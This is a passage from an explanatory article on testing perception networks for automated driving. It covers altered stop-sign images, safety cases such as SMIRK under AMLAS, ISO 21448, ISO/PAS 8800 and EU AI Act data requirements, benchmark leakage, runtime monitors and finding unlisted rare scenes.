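Generated pictures need the same check. Sahu and Carlan altered pictures of stop signs until the pictures triggered patterns of activity inside a network that the original test set had not. The network missed 98% of the stop signs in the altered pictures, compared with 3% in the originals. This result may reflect the strangeness of the pictures more than how the network handles stop signs on real roads. Sahu and Carlan say that developers should check whether such artificial attacks could occur within the ODD.

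A reasonable policy is to treat a simulated failure as a possible real failure and try to reproduce it with real sensors. A simulated success is weak evidence until the paired comparison has shown that the simulator is reliable for that type of scene.

### Test data in a safety case

Developers present test results as part of a safety case. Schwalbe (2023), *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, describes a safety case as a documented body of evidence with a convincing argument that a system is adequately safe for a given use in a given environment. For a claim about performance, Schwalbe asks for suitable metrics, statistical significance, representative test data and stated assumptions about the rest of the system.

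Borg and colleagues published a complete example in 2022 for the learned component of SMIRK, a pedestrian-braking system that runs in a simulator. They followed AMLAS, University of York guidance that leads from the safety requirements of the whole system to those for the learned component, its data, training and tests. At the data stage, developers have to justify that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.

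SMIRK shows that such an argument can be completed, but Borg and colleagues deliberately kept the ODD very small and used a simulator, where they could decide which pedestrians exist. The argument for a car in a real city would need the same steps, but it would have to cover far more conditions that nobody controls.

The main standards and laws set out what developers must address and leave most of the numbers to them:

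| Document | What it demands | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Developers analyse triggering conditions and show that the remaining risk, including from unknown scenarios, is acceptable | How to collect the data, and how much risk is acceptable |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a specification for AI in road vehicles | Developers set requirements for their datasets, look for shortcomings and maintain the data over the system's life | How many examples each condition needs |
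| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Test data are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose; developers identify gaps | What "sufficiently" means for a rare group |

Sahu and Carlan criticise ISO 21448 for requiring datasets that approximate the real world without giving practical guidance on collecting them. Some of that vagueness is unavoidable, because a highway truck and a hospital scanner need different data. But it means two companies can meet the same requirement with datasets that include very different numbers of wheelchair users.

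A random sample is representative but contains very few wheelchair users. Completeness requires adding more of them, which makes the sample less representative. Developers can satisfy both requirements by testing enough examples of each slice and reweighting the results.

An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI. They now apply from December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. Most of these duties do not apply directly to cars because the EU regulates cars through its vehicle-approval rules, which are meant to take the Act's requirements into account.

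### Scenes that nobody listed

All these methods rely at some point on categories that people understand, such as fog, geese or roadworks. But a neural network may have trouble with a texture or contrast that people have no word for. Xia and colleagues partly avoid this problem by starting from the model's errors and then grouping similar ones. The groups included crowded places where the walker stopped, and encounters with scooters and cyclists. However, their program describes each episode by its objects and movements, so it would probably put errors caused by a certain kind of shadow into different groups. A random sample of new recordings contains few rare examples, but it is a useful supplement because it can include categories that nobody has named.

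Developers can also train on a rare set once it is published, or tune their systems until the score rises. Huang and colleagues therefore keep 1,000 clips private, which prevents direct training but not gradual tuning over many submissions. Mao and colleagues took their test images from existing datasets, including some that developers had used to train several of the tested models. If those models were trained on some of the test images, they may miss rare objects even more often than the results suggest.

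For scene types that are still unknown, Sahu and Carlan recommend a runtime monitor, software that checks the network's inputs during operation and rejects those unlike anything in its data. When they added artificial snow to pictures of stop signs, the network missed 33% of the signs overall, but only 8% in the pictures the monitor accepted. Judging the monitor also requires knowing what share of the pictures it rejected, because a monitor that rejected nearly all of them would prevent missed signs but leave the car unable to drive.

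Sahu and Carlan also want developers to keep adding newly discovered scenes to the test data throughout a system's life. When a fleet meets a new type of scene, developers should put some of the people and places into the training data and keep others for testing. Otherwise, the test will only show that the network has memorized the incident. They should also keep the old test set unchanged so they can still compare versions, and report results on the new scenes separately. They could use a Good-Turing estimate from each month's random recordings to check whether new types are becoming less frequent.

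When a detector misses an object, the log has no entry for it, so developers need other signals to find these scenes, such as a lidar echo where the camera network reported nothing, a safety driver's intervention, or sudden braking by another car. If the detector misses a pedestrian who steps back to avoid the car, and none of these signals occurs, developers will not know to add the scene to the test set.
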